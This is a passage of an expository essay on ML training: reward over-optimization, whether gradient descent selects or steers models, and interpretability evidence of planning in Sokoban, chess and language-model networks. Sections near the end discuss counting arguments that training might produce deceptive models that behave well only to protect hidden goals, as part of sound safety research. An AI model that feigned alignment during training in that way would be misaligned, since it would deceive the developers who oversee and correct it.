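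Later work found the same pattern in training methods that skip the separate proxy network and adjust the language model directly to match people's choices. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for true quality. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the result is stronger evidence for the rise and fall in quality than for the exact formula. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes over-optimization as persisting across reinforcement learning, direct methods and selection among finished replies.

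Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad and colleagues derived one. With $M$ comparisons between pairs of replies, the data can say something about at most $2M$ replies, so optimization can't reliably find anything better than the best of those. If a fraction $p$ of them are relevant to a given prompt, the true gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

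More optimization can help when the divergence $K$ is small, but once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40% if every reply is relevant.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter network as the judge and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates and an idealised version of reinforcement learning that gives each reply more weight the higher its proxy score. With both methods, the highest true gain grew roughly like $\sqrt{\ln M}$, far more slowly than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is clear but the evidence for the square root is weaker. The idealised version reweighted replies from an unchanged model instead of training it, so the results don't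 show how actual reinforcement learning would behave.

A constant sensor error shifts a feedback controller's result by a constant amount, whereas best-of-n finds larger errors as it draws more candidates. If the tub's thermometer reads 1 degree too high, the rule $u=-x$ keeps the water about 1 degree too cold however long the controller runs. This offset lowers the chance of staying in the band for 100 steps from 76% to 10%. The controller is safer than best-of-n only as long as the sensor's error stays small in every state the system reaches. For example, a heat-seeking missile that turns toward a flare has a stable steering rule, but each correction takes it farther from the aircraft.

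## Whether gradient descent selects among models or steers one

Gradient descent looks more like steering than selection, because it changes a single set of weights and, on simple functions, follows the same equation as a feedback controller. People who write about machine learning often say instead that training selects a model, as if gradient descent searched through the possible networks and picked one. A test from the philosophy of biology helps decide which description fits.

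### Admitted or taught

Elliott Sober set out the test in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Suppose every child in a classroom reads well. The school may have admitted only good readers, or the teacher may have taught each child to read. Selective admission would explain why the class consists of good readers, but not why a particular pupil reads well, since she would read just as well if the school had turned her away. Sober thought that natural selection likewise can't explain why an individual organism has its traits rather than different ones, as Helgeson puts it in *What selection can and cannot explain* (2013). Karen Neander objected in 1988 that selection repeated over many generations also affects which variants arise next, and so helps explain where traits come from.

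The biologist Richard Lewontin drew a similar distinction. In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Levins and Lewontin (1983) call change transformational if a group changes because each of its members does. Stars change this way, since each passes through the same life history, and so do Lamarck's giraffes, since each stretches its own neck. Change is variational if the members differ from one another and some kinds become more common while others disappear. Levins and Lewontin knew of no variational process in history except the evolution of organisms, but clonal selection in the immune system is also variational.

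A single training run is teaching by both tests. It has one set of weights, and each update changes the weights left by the previous one. The network comes to recognise cats, for example, because thousands of updates changed it, not because other networks were rejected. Levins and Lewontin describe transformational change, such as the life of a star, as an unfolding from within that the environment only sets off or blocks. A training run differs because the training data determine the direction of every update. Admission happens outside the run, when developers train several networks with different settings and keep the best.

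### Guessing until the data fit

Gradient descent could still resemble selection in one way. A large network has far more weights than it needs to fit its training examples, so a huge number of settings fit them perfectly. Only some of these settings generalise, meaning they also work on new examples. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, according to which the settings that generalise take up much more of the space of possible weights than those that don't. If so, gradient descent ends up at a good setting for the same reason a dart thrown at random usually hits the largest region of a board.

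The hypothesis suggests an experiment called guess and check. A program draws all the weights at random, tests whether the network gets every training example right, and starts again if it doesn't. This is pure selection, since each guess is independent of the last. If the networks it accepts generalise as well as trained ones, the generalisation comes from the network's architecture rather than from gradient descent.

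A very small network shows how an architecture can favour some functions over others. Suppose its output is $\max(0, wx)$ and its input $x is always positive. Every negative $w$ gives the zero function, while each positive $w$ gives a different function. If we draw $w$ from a range centred on zero, half the draws give the zero function, which is the simplest one available.

Nobody could train a useful language model by guessing its weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance of randomly drawing weights that behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. The chance was about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, or 1.2 billion bits of selection on Yudkowsky's measure. Other weights might work just as well, so the chance of drawing some equally capable model is higher, but by an unknown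 amount.

The volume hypothesis doesn't require anyone to make these guesses. It concerns only where training ends up. In its strongest form, training draws weights $\theta$ with a probability density proportional to

$$\rho(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)}$$

where $\rho$ is the density from which the starting weights come and $L$ is the error on the training data. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They prefer a weaker version, in which the chance of ending in a particular low-error region is proportional to the region's total volume, weighted by $\rho$. They also found that networks which had memorised their data and generalised badly occupied smaller regions, as either version would predict.

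### What the guessing experiments found

Chiang and colleagues found that guessed and trained networks generalised about equally well. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced this result to a poor choice of starting weights. They trained networks to tell handwritten 0s from 7s using only 16 examples. With the original starting weights, networks trained by gradient descent got 83.6% of new images right and guessed networks got 82.8%. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guessed networks hardly changed.

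The original starting weights were so large that the network became extremely confident as soon as it got all 16 examples right. Its measured error was then close to zero, which made the slope close to zero too, so training practically stopped. Guessing isn't affected, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same number doesn't change which answer these networks give.

Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from guessed networks that already fitted the data, and further training improved almost all of them. So the well-performing networks occupied only a small part of the volume that fitted the examples, and gradient descent moved toward that part. Gradient descent gave better results with wider networks, which have more units in each layer, but guessing did not. Deeper networks, which have more layers, generally made guessing worse and gave gradient descent no advantage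 either.

Peleg and Hein had to keep their experiments small, with at most 32 training examples, because a random function rarely labels many examples correctly. When each example has two possible labels, a random function gets all 16 of 16 examples right once in 65,536 tries on average, and all 32 of 32 once in about 4 billion.

A proof avoids this limit. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorization, where a program must reconstruct a table of numbers from fewer measurements than the table has entries. This is possible if the table has a simple pattern. In a multiplication table, for example, the first row and first column determine everything else. The program represents the table as a product of weight matrices, which behaves like a simple neural network.

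They proved that as the matrices get wider, guessing becomes no better than chance on whatever the measurements don't determine. The entries of a product of very wide random matrices behave like independent random numbers, so keeping only the guesses that match the measurements provides no information about the rest of the table. By contrast, gradient descent from small starting weights provably finds the pattern in at least one version of the problem, with two layers and no nonlinear units, so the volume hypothesis is false here.

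Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to a table with the multiplication pattern, so most guesses have roughly the right form before anyone checks them. Alexander and colleagues proved that guessing almost always succeeds as depth grows, if the true table has exactly this pattern and the program keeps the product at a fixed size. The theorem on width is more general, but it requires units that treat positive and negative inputs symmetrically, which excludes the most common kind. It also fixes in advance how closely a guess must match the measurements. The proofs show that the answer depends on the architecture, but they don't settle it for the networks that people use.

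### More data

Other evidence favoured the volume hypothesis. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) measured volumes for a small network that separates points on two-dimensional spirals. Among settings that fitted the training data, those that filled most of the volume did very well on new points.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the unfavourable experiments had used very little data and the favourable ones more. They tested the range in between with image classifiers whose weights could only be 1 or −1. Even the smallest had 75,958 weights, too many to find a network that gets 600 images right by guessing weights at random. They instead used random walks that flip a few weights at a time, some of which took almost four weeks. The more often a walk has visited networks with a given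 accuracy, the less likely it is to enter such networks again. Once it visits every accuracy about equally often, the size of this correction for each accuracy shows how much volume the networks with that accuracy fill.

The table shows how many new images the smallest network classified correctly. "Guessing" means the accuracy shared by the largest volume of settings that fitted all the training images.

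| Training images | Digits, guessing | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, guessing | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent's lead shrank from about 30 percentage points to 13.5 on digits, and from 27 to 9 on clothing. Two larger networks showed a similar pattern, although in one the lead on digits grew again between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

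The conclusion is weaker for digits than for clothing. A lead measured in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On digits, guessing made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Networks with two-valued weights and 600 training images are also very different from a language model, and nobody has made the comparison at that scale.

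Even perfect agreement would show only that the results match, as they did for the two tub controllers. A trained network and a guessed one could have equally good weights, although the first got them through correction and the second because a program discarded all the other guesses.

### When keeping good mutations becomes steering

The mechanisms themselves can also converge. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed about the simplest form of neuroevolution, which is training a network by mutation and selection. Their procedure never calculates a slope. It adds a small random number to every weight, measures the new error, and keeps or rejects the mutation by the simulated annealing rule at a fixed temperature of $1/\beta$, so it accepts an increase of $\Delta U$ in the error with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta U}$.

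With a single weight, we can see why this amounts to gradient descent. Let $g$ be the slope of the error, taken as positive, and let the mutation $\epsilon$ have mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The procedure keeps every downward mutation. For small mutations, it keeps an upward one with probability of about $1-\beta g\epsilon$. If it kept everything, the average movement would be zero, so the average comes entirely from the upward mutations that it rejects:

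$$-\beta g\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\epsilon^2\,;\,\epsilon>0\right]=-\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,g$$

This is a gradient descent step with a step size of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. Whitelam and colleagues proved that the same holds for any number of weights, with random noise added to the movement. If the procedure rejects every increase in error, the weights still drift downhill, but their speed doesn't depend on how steep the slope is.

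The match with gradient descent holds for the average over many runs, and it becomes exact only as the size of the mutations approaches zero. The error must also depend only on the weights, so that testing the same network twice gives the same result. Whitelam and colleagues checked the theory on networks with 90 and 7,489 weights that learned a sine curve. Averages over 100 to 1,000 runs followed gradient descent closely, but single runs scattered widely, and the match failed with larger mutations. The proof covers one network that mutates repeatedly, but not populations whose members exchange parts, as in sexual reproduction.

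The procedure is also inefficient in large networks. If it keeps only improvements, it moves down the slope by an average of about $0.4\sigma$ per trial, while each mutation has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ weights. With a billion weights, the average progress is about one 80,000th of the mutation's length. Gradient descent instead calculates the downhill direction and moves along it.

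When mutations are small enough, keeping the good ones is a way of steering. Each trial compares two candidates, but over thousands of trials we see one set of weights moving down a slope. Whether a process is selection or control therefore depends as much on how far apart the candidates are as on whether it compares them.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, goes further and places natural selection, gradient descent and many other methods under one formula. He starts from the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to divide the change in an average into two parts:

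$$\Delta\bar\theta=\sum_i \Delta q_i\,\theta_i+\sum_i q_i'\,\Delta\theta_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of the population with value $\theta_i$, and $q_i'$ is that group's share afterwards. Suppose half the pupils in Sober's classroom read at level 2 and half at level 4. The school changes its admissions so that three quarters of the pupils come from the stronger group, then teaches everyone up one level. The average rises from 3 to 4.5. The first sum is the 0.5 due to admissions, and the second is the 1 due to teaching.

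For a single network, $q$ is always 1, so the first sum is zero and all the change counts as teaching. Frank reaches gradient descent another way, starting from a population, where selection moves the average trait by the slope of fitness multiplied by the amount of variation. As the population narrows to a single point, the variation disappears, and Frank replaces it with another measure of how far to move for a given slope, which gives the two formulas the same form. This is useful for comparing algorithms, but Frank describes the law, as he derives it, as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts", so we can't infer from the shared form whether a process had any variants to choose from.

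### Random changes to large language models

Researchers have also compared these methods directly, on language models with billions of weights. Evolution strategies are a family of training methods that make $n$ randomly altered copies of the weights, $\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i$, and give each a score $R_i$. A common version rescales the scores so that they average zero, then updates the original weights:

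$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The update moves the weights toward copies that score above average and away from the others. For example, suppose the model with one weight has an error of $(w-3)^2$. At $w=0$, copies at 0.1 and −0.1 have errors of 8.41 and 9.61. Dividing the difference in error by the distance between the copies gives a slope of −6, which matches the derivative. An evolution strategy therefore uses the comparison between candidates to steer the weights, and keeps none of the candidates.

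Since each copy tests only one random direction, many researchers expected the method to fail with billions of weights. In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues used it to fine-tune language models of up to 8 billion weights with only 30 copies per update. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the method did better than two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. Both generate answers, score them, and use gradients to make high-scoring answers more likely. Countdown was the main test, so the result shows that the method can work at this scale, but not that it is generally better.

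*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) presents a training method that selects among models without steering any of them. The method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a pretrained model, tests each on some training problems, and keeps the best 50, which vote on the answer to each new problem. Gan and Isola describe the training phase as essentially best-of-n applied to weights instead of replies. With equal training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, using models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights.

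Trying random weight changes and keeping the good ones works because good changes are common near the weights of a large pretrained model. Gan and Isola measured the share of random changes that raised a model's score by a given amount, which grew steadily with model size. Most of the altered models improved at one task and got worse at others. The same method did almost nothing for a model with random weights, and it failed on GPT-2, a small early language model.

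The main comparison favours RandOpt in that its 50 models each answer every question, while PPO and GRPO answer only once. RandOpt was much less effective when it kept only its best model, and voting also helped the other methods. On Countdown, PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies all reached about 79% when their models voted over 50 answers. But a single model can keep most of the group's improvement. When Gan and Isola trained one 1.5-billion-weight model on the group's answers, it solved 74.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 76.4% for the group and 58.8% for the original model.

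Some of the improvement was superficial. On the same school problems, with a 3-billion-weight model, RandOpt corrected the format on 19.0% of questions, where the original model had found the right number but presented it wrongly. It corrected the number itself on another 12.3%. GRPO's gains were also a mixture of these two kinds.

By Sober's test, selection and gradient descent each explain something about a model that RandOpt keeps. Selection alone explains why we have this model rather than one of the other 4,999, since no training made it better than them. But RandOpt could find it among 5,000 guesses only because gradient descent had already moved the weights to a region where good changes are common. Gan and Isola also saw returns level off as they added guesses, which may mean that harder improvements lie farther away and need a more structured search.

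### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If random changes can compete with reinforcement learning, perhaps reinforcement learning doesn't teach a model much either. The dispute is about training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. GRPO, one method for this training, reinforces the answers that score above their group's average. It therefore selects among answers to steer the weights, and it can't reinforce an answer the model never produces.

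In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether such training lets a model solve problems that the original model could not. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given tens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made the original model's correct answers more likely without adding new ones, and had lost some.

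For example, suppose the original model solves problem A on 40% of attempts and problem B on 2%, while the trained model always solves A and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the original averages 21% and the trained model 50%. With five attempts, the original is slightly ahead. With 200, the original averages 99%, and the trained model is still at 50%.

In one of several replies, Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected in 2025 that with hundreds of attempts a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When they counted an attempt only if another language model judged its reasoning correct too, the trained model stayed ahead. Their objection is good for mathematics problems with short answers but weaker for programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass a set of tests.

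Others trained for longer or on different tasks. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model of 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original had failed in every sampled attempt. Fang Wu and colleagues found that models from this work had generally lost more correct solutions than they had gained. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to combine more than two, although training on single operations didn't produce this skill. This is the clearest evidence for a new ability, because the operations were invented and the model can't have seen such combinations in pretraining.

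Evidence on the other side also grew. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du reported in 2025 that sampling a model's most likely answers more often, without any training, worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning and sometimes better. Gan and Isola cite a 2026 result by Morris and colleagues, who improved a model's mathematical reasoning by adjusting only 13 parameters. At 16 bits each, these parameters hold 208 bits, which is far too few to describe a new way of doing mathematics, so most of the skill must already have been in the model.

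The two sides disagree partly because "only reweighting" sounds like less than it is. If training rewards correct answers and penalises divergence from the original model with strength $\lambda$, the best possible result gives an answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\lambda=0.1$, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. A model that solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts would then solve it 96% of the time. For someone who uses the model once, that is a new ability, even though every correct answer was already possible.

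The evidence suggests that short training runs on familiar kinds of problem mostly reweight what the model can already do, and that longer runs or problems with parts to combine can build something new. Many small reweightings can also add up to something new. If a model learns to take one step reliably, it starts to produce two-step solutions often enough for the next round of training to reinforce them, much as cumulative selection builds on partial successes.

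### Counting possible models

Some arguments about AI risk rely on counting the models that training could produce. According to one that Joe Carlsmith examined in 2023, training might be more likely to produce a deceptive model than one that wants what its developers want, because far more goals would lead a capable model to behave well in training merely to protect those goals. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that similar counting would predict that networks memorise their training data and fail on everything else, because far more functions do that than generalise. Evan Hubinger answered that the right things to count are weight settings, not functions, because a simple function corresponds to more settings than a complex one.

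Hubinger's answer needs something like the volume hypothesis. If gradient descent ends up in regions in proportion to their volume, then volume is the right thing to count. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, counting by volume would have predicted about 83% accuracy, while gradient descent achieved 96%. In wide matrix factorization, it would have predicted chance performance, but gradient descent finds the pattern. The clothing results suggest that counting becomes more accurate with more data. But all these experiments measured accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data. The counting argument compares models that behave equally well in training but differ in their goals, and nobody has measured the volume that each kind of model occupies.

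If gradient descent steers, counting the possible end points isn't enough, because the path matters too. Someone who argues that training leads to deceptive goals would then have to show that each stage on the way to them reduces the training error, or at least doesn't raise it. Someone who disagrees would have to show that the model acquires a harmless goal first and that further training wouldn't replace it.

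For reinforcement learning, the pass@k dispute affects what developers can check before training. If training mostly reweights what the original model already does, they can sample that model and look for behaviour that training might amplify. They would need about 3 million replies to have a 95% chance of seeing something that occurs once in a million. If training builds new abilities, even a perfect survey of the original model could miss behaviour that appears later.

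### Comparing training with evolution

A related argument is that training might produce systems that pursue something other than the training objective, as evolution did when it selected humans for reproduction and produced people who use contraceptives. Critics often reply that evolution makes blind changes, whereas gradient descent calculates the direction of each change. Whitelam and colleagues' proof weakens this reply because small blind changes follow, on average, the same path as gradient descent. A difference in how two processes find their direction doesn't by itself show that they will produce different goals.

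A more important difference is what each process changes. Evolution changes genomes, and a genome alone doesn't determine what an organism will be like. Levins and Lewontin give the example of fruit flies with normal genes, which grow about 1,100 light-receptor cells in each eye at 15°C but only 750 at 30°C. Human goals depend even more on what happens after conception, because people learn most of them during their lives. Evolution can't correct what a brain has learned. Gradient descent changes the weights that produce a network's behaviour, so it can correct behaviour that raises the training error.

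This makes contraception a poor guide to how a network will behave on the kinds of example it trains on, but a better guide to how it will behave in unfamiliar situations, where gradient descent has had no errors to correct, just as contraceptives were absent while humans evolved. The comparison with evolution also fits developers who try many training recipes and keep the ones that produce good models. Like a genome, a recipe shapes a learner without containing what the learner will learn.

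## What trained networks do inside: search, look-ahead or stored responses

Gradient descent corrects a network's behaviour regardless of how the network produces it. A network that plays chess well might compare possible moves before choosing one, or it might have learned many rules that map positions directly to moves. We can't tell which from the moves alone, so researchers have begun to examine the network's internal computations.

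### What would count as internal search

Suppose a chess network sacrifices a knight, which leads to checkmate on its next move. The network may have a stored response, meaning that the position resembles many training positions where a sacrifice was right, and the weights connect that pattern to the move. It may look ahead along one line of play, representing the pawn capturing the knight and the rook then giving mate, and use this to choose the sacrifice. Or it may search by representing several lines, evaluating each one, and playing the first move of the best.

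Evidence of internal search has to show that the network represents several options, evaluates each one, and makes its choice because of those evaluations. Look-ahead along one line involves only one option. A network that uses a stored response doesn't consider any options, even if training produced that response from millions of comparisons, just as a controller can look up its response in a table that an engineer computed in advance.

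Probes are one of the two main tools researchers use to study what a trained network does inside. A probe is a small classifier trained to read something from the network's activations, such as where a piece will move next. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. If a probe does far better on the trained network than on one with random weights, the trained network has made that information easy to read, but it may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict this model's outputs far in advance, although counting takes no planning.

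Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the network on two slightly different inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. In a related method called steering, they add a chosen pattern to the activations.

### Short descriptions and limited computing time

People argued about whether trained networks search internally before anyone had found much evidence that they do. Hubinger and his co-authors suggested in 2019 that if training favours solutions that are simple to describe, it might favour search, because search compresses a complicated policy. The rules of chess and a simple search program fit on a few pages, while a list of good moves for every position would be too long to store.

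Ivan Vendrov argued that this overlooks how much computation search uses. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, and using it to generate and score options leaves less for a policy that could have produced a better answer directly. For example, a network that examined ten chess moves separately could give each only a tenth of its computation. AlphaZero's success with search is consistent with this argument, because its search runs the network hundreds of times per move and so isn't limited to the computation of a single run.

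How much computation search takes depends on the problem. If a network can work on ten options together, they take less than ten times the computation of one. Search also makes more sense when a good answer is easier to recognise than to guess. In a maze, for instance, it is hard to guess the way out but easy to see that a path has reached a wall.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game or a search algorithm. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one step to the next. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each action.

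This network played as though it planned. When it received the first screen ten times before it had to move, its solve rate rose by 4.7%. But extra time might also help a network that only applies rules of thumb.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network of this kind formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. This test is a little easier to pass than the one for search, since a network could pass it by revising a single plan. The researchers trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square of the board, whether the network would later push a box from it and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, these routes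 came to match its later behaviour more closely.

They then used the probes to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the player took the long route in 90 to 99% of levels, and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81%. With random patterns of similar size, those figures were only 28 to 34% and 4 to 32%, so the network acts on these plans.

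The evidence that the network evaluates its routes was less systematic. In some examples, it first marked out a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route was impossible. It extended several routes at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Bush and colleagues compared this to a parallel search from both ends.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network with this design. Its memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. They found that 59 of them store routes. In a channel for "right", for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. When they erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37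 lowered it by 10.5%.

The network builds a route as follows:

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets with possible directions.
2. Fixed connections between neighbouring squares extend these marks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They continue straight ahead more readily than they turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same connections carry these back along a route that runs into an obstacle, which erases the route's last few steps and can eventually remove all of it.
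4. Where two routes send the same box in different directions, each weakens the other until the stronger one remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step on a level where a box could go down then right, or right then down. Both routes appeared at first, and the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When they cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

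This network represents several options, and the competition between them determines what it does. Its evaluation is cruder than a chess program's. Obstacles weaken a route and targets strengthen it, but the evaluation doesn't measure a route's length, even though each step reduced the network's reward during training. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes. Its choice therefore depends partly on which route connects first rather than on a comparison of scores.

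The researchers consider the network an example of a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment, with the numbers in the route channels serving as a learned value function. That seems reasonable if something this simple counts as evaluation. The mechanism is more general than a set of stored solutions. The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers strengthened the extending connections by a factor of 1.4.

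The mechanism also shows how a network can reduce the computational burden that worried Vendrov. The network applies the same connections to every square at once, so it extends all routes in parallel. However, it still uses more than half of its channels to represent routes. Sokoban also suits this design unusually well because every push moves a box to a neighbouring square.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

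Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a network with a tree search. Researchers have studied the network on its own. Like AlphaZero's network, it learned from the moves the search chose, and it plays well even when it picks each move in a single pass. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and its attention heads pass information between parts of the input. In Leela, each part is one square of the board, so researchers can examine what the network stores for each square.

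Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, selected about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles that Leela's network solved but a weaker network didn't. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook moves to h4 with checkmate. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board on which the winning move no longer worked as well. They then copied the network's activations on the altered board into its run on the original, one square at a time.

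In the middle layers, the square where the third move lands had much more influence than most other squares. On average, patching it lowered the odds of the correct first move by enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. One attention head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in that head to zero was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

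So the network uses information about a future move to choose its current one. The puzzles were unusually difficult, and most involved sacrifices, so the network may choose many ordinary moves without looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues also studied only the winning line and didn't test whether the network compares it with other lines.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer lines and to alternative lines. Probes found some information about the seventh move, but their accuracy was low. Cruz also used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network represents both lines and that what happens later in each affects its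 choice. However, Cruz found no separate score for each line and couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed each layer's activations through the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle or late layer gave the right move but the final output did not. Patching and probing gave similar results on these "forgotten" puzzles and on solved ones, so the look-ahead was still working.

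The last layers seem to override the correct move in favour of safer play. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues steered a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The same steering raised its success on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

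Leela's network also has an output that estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose. A simple search that tried both moves and compared the estimates would usually have picked the right one. So the move the network chooses in a single pass doesn't reliably match its own evaluation of the resulting positions. When the researchers ran the tree search that produces the training examples, it preferred the correct move in 99.4% of these puzzles, so the training objective doesn't explain the errors either.

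### Rhymes and other planned words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. To write a rhyming couplet, it could choose each word as it comes and look for a rhyme only at the end, or pick the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku looks ahead to a rhyme before writing the line that ends in it. They gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and it answered, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that patterns for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead, so the words before the rhyme changed too. The model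 had two options available and wrote toward one of them. The experiment doesn't show that it scored them, since the carrot may simply have activated one word more strongly.

Nainani and colleagues gave the same line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. It also produced a rhyme, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but they found no sign that it had planned the rhyme. The patterns for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to calculate a number with the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Just before it wrote the opening bracket, it already represented the 2 that comes later. When the researchers suppressed the 2, the model wrote an incorrect program.

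Hanna and Ameisen studied how such planning changes with size in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if its internal pattern for a later word both caused that word to appear and influenced the words leading up to it. In one task, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Suppressing the pattern for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening that pattern helped even models that usually failed.

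This is look-ahead over one or two words, and the models seldom planned further. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme that the larger models had stored at the end of a couplet's first line, about 40% of the second lines ended in the new rhyme. But the earlier words in the changed lines didn't lead up to it. With the last word removed, the models were as likely to produce the new rhyme after their original line as after the changed one. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning takes so much of a model's capacity that models learn simpler ways to reduce the error first, which fits Vendrov's argument.

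In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion with 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took second lines that the models had written for rhyming couplets, removed the final word, and asked the models to supply it without seeing the first line. The models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the second line must have been leading toward it. Steering a model toward a new rhyme worked about as well, so the topic of the first line can't explain the result.

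The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues tested whether the models prepared at all, and even a weak tendency to do so is enough to beat chance. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the patterns they could identify as rhymes, and their method missed many, so they could have overlooked a weak effect. The larger models did better in both studies.

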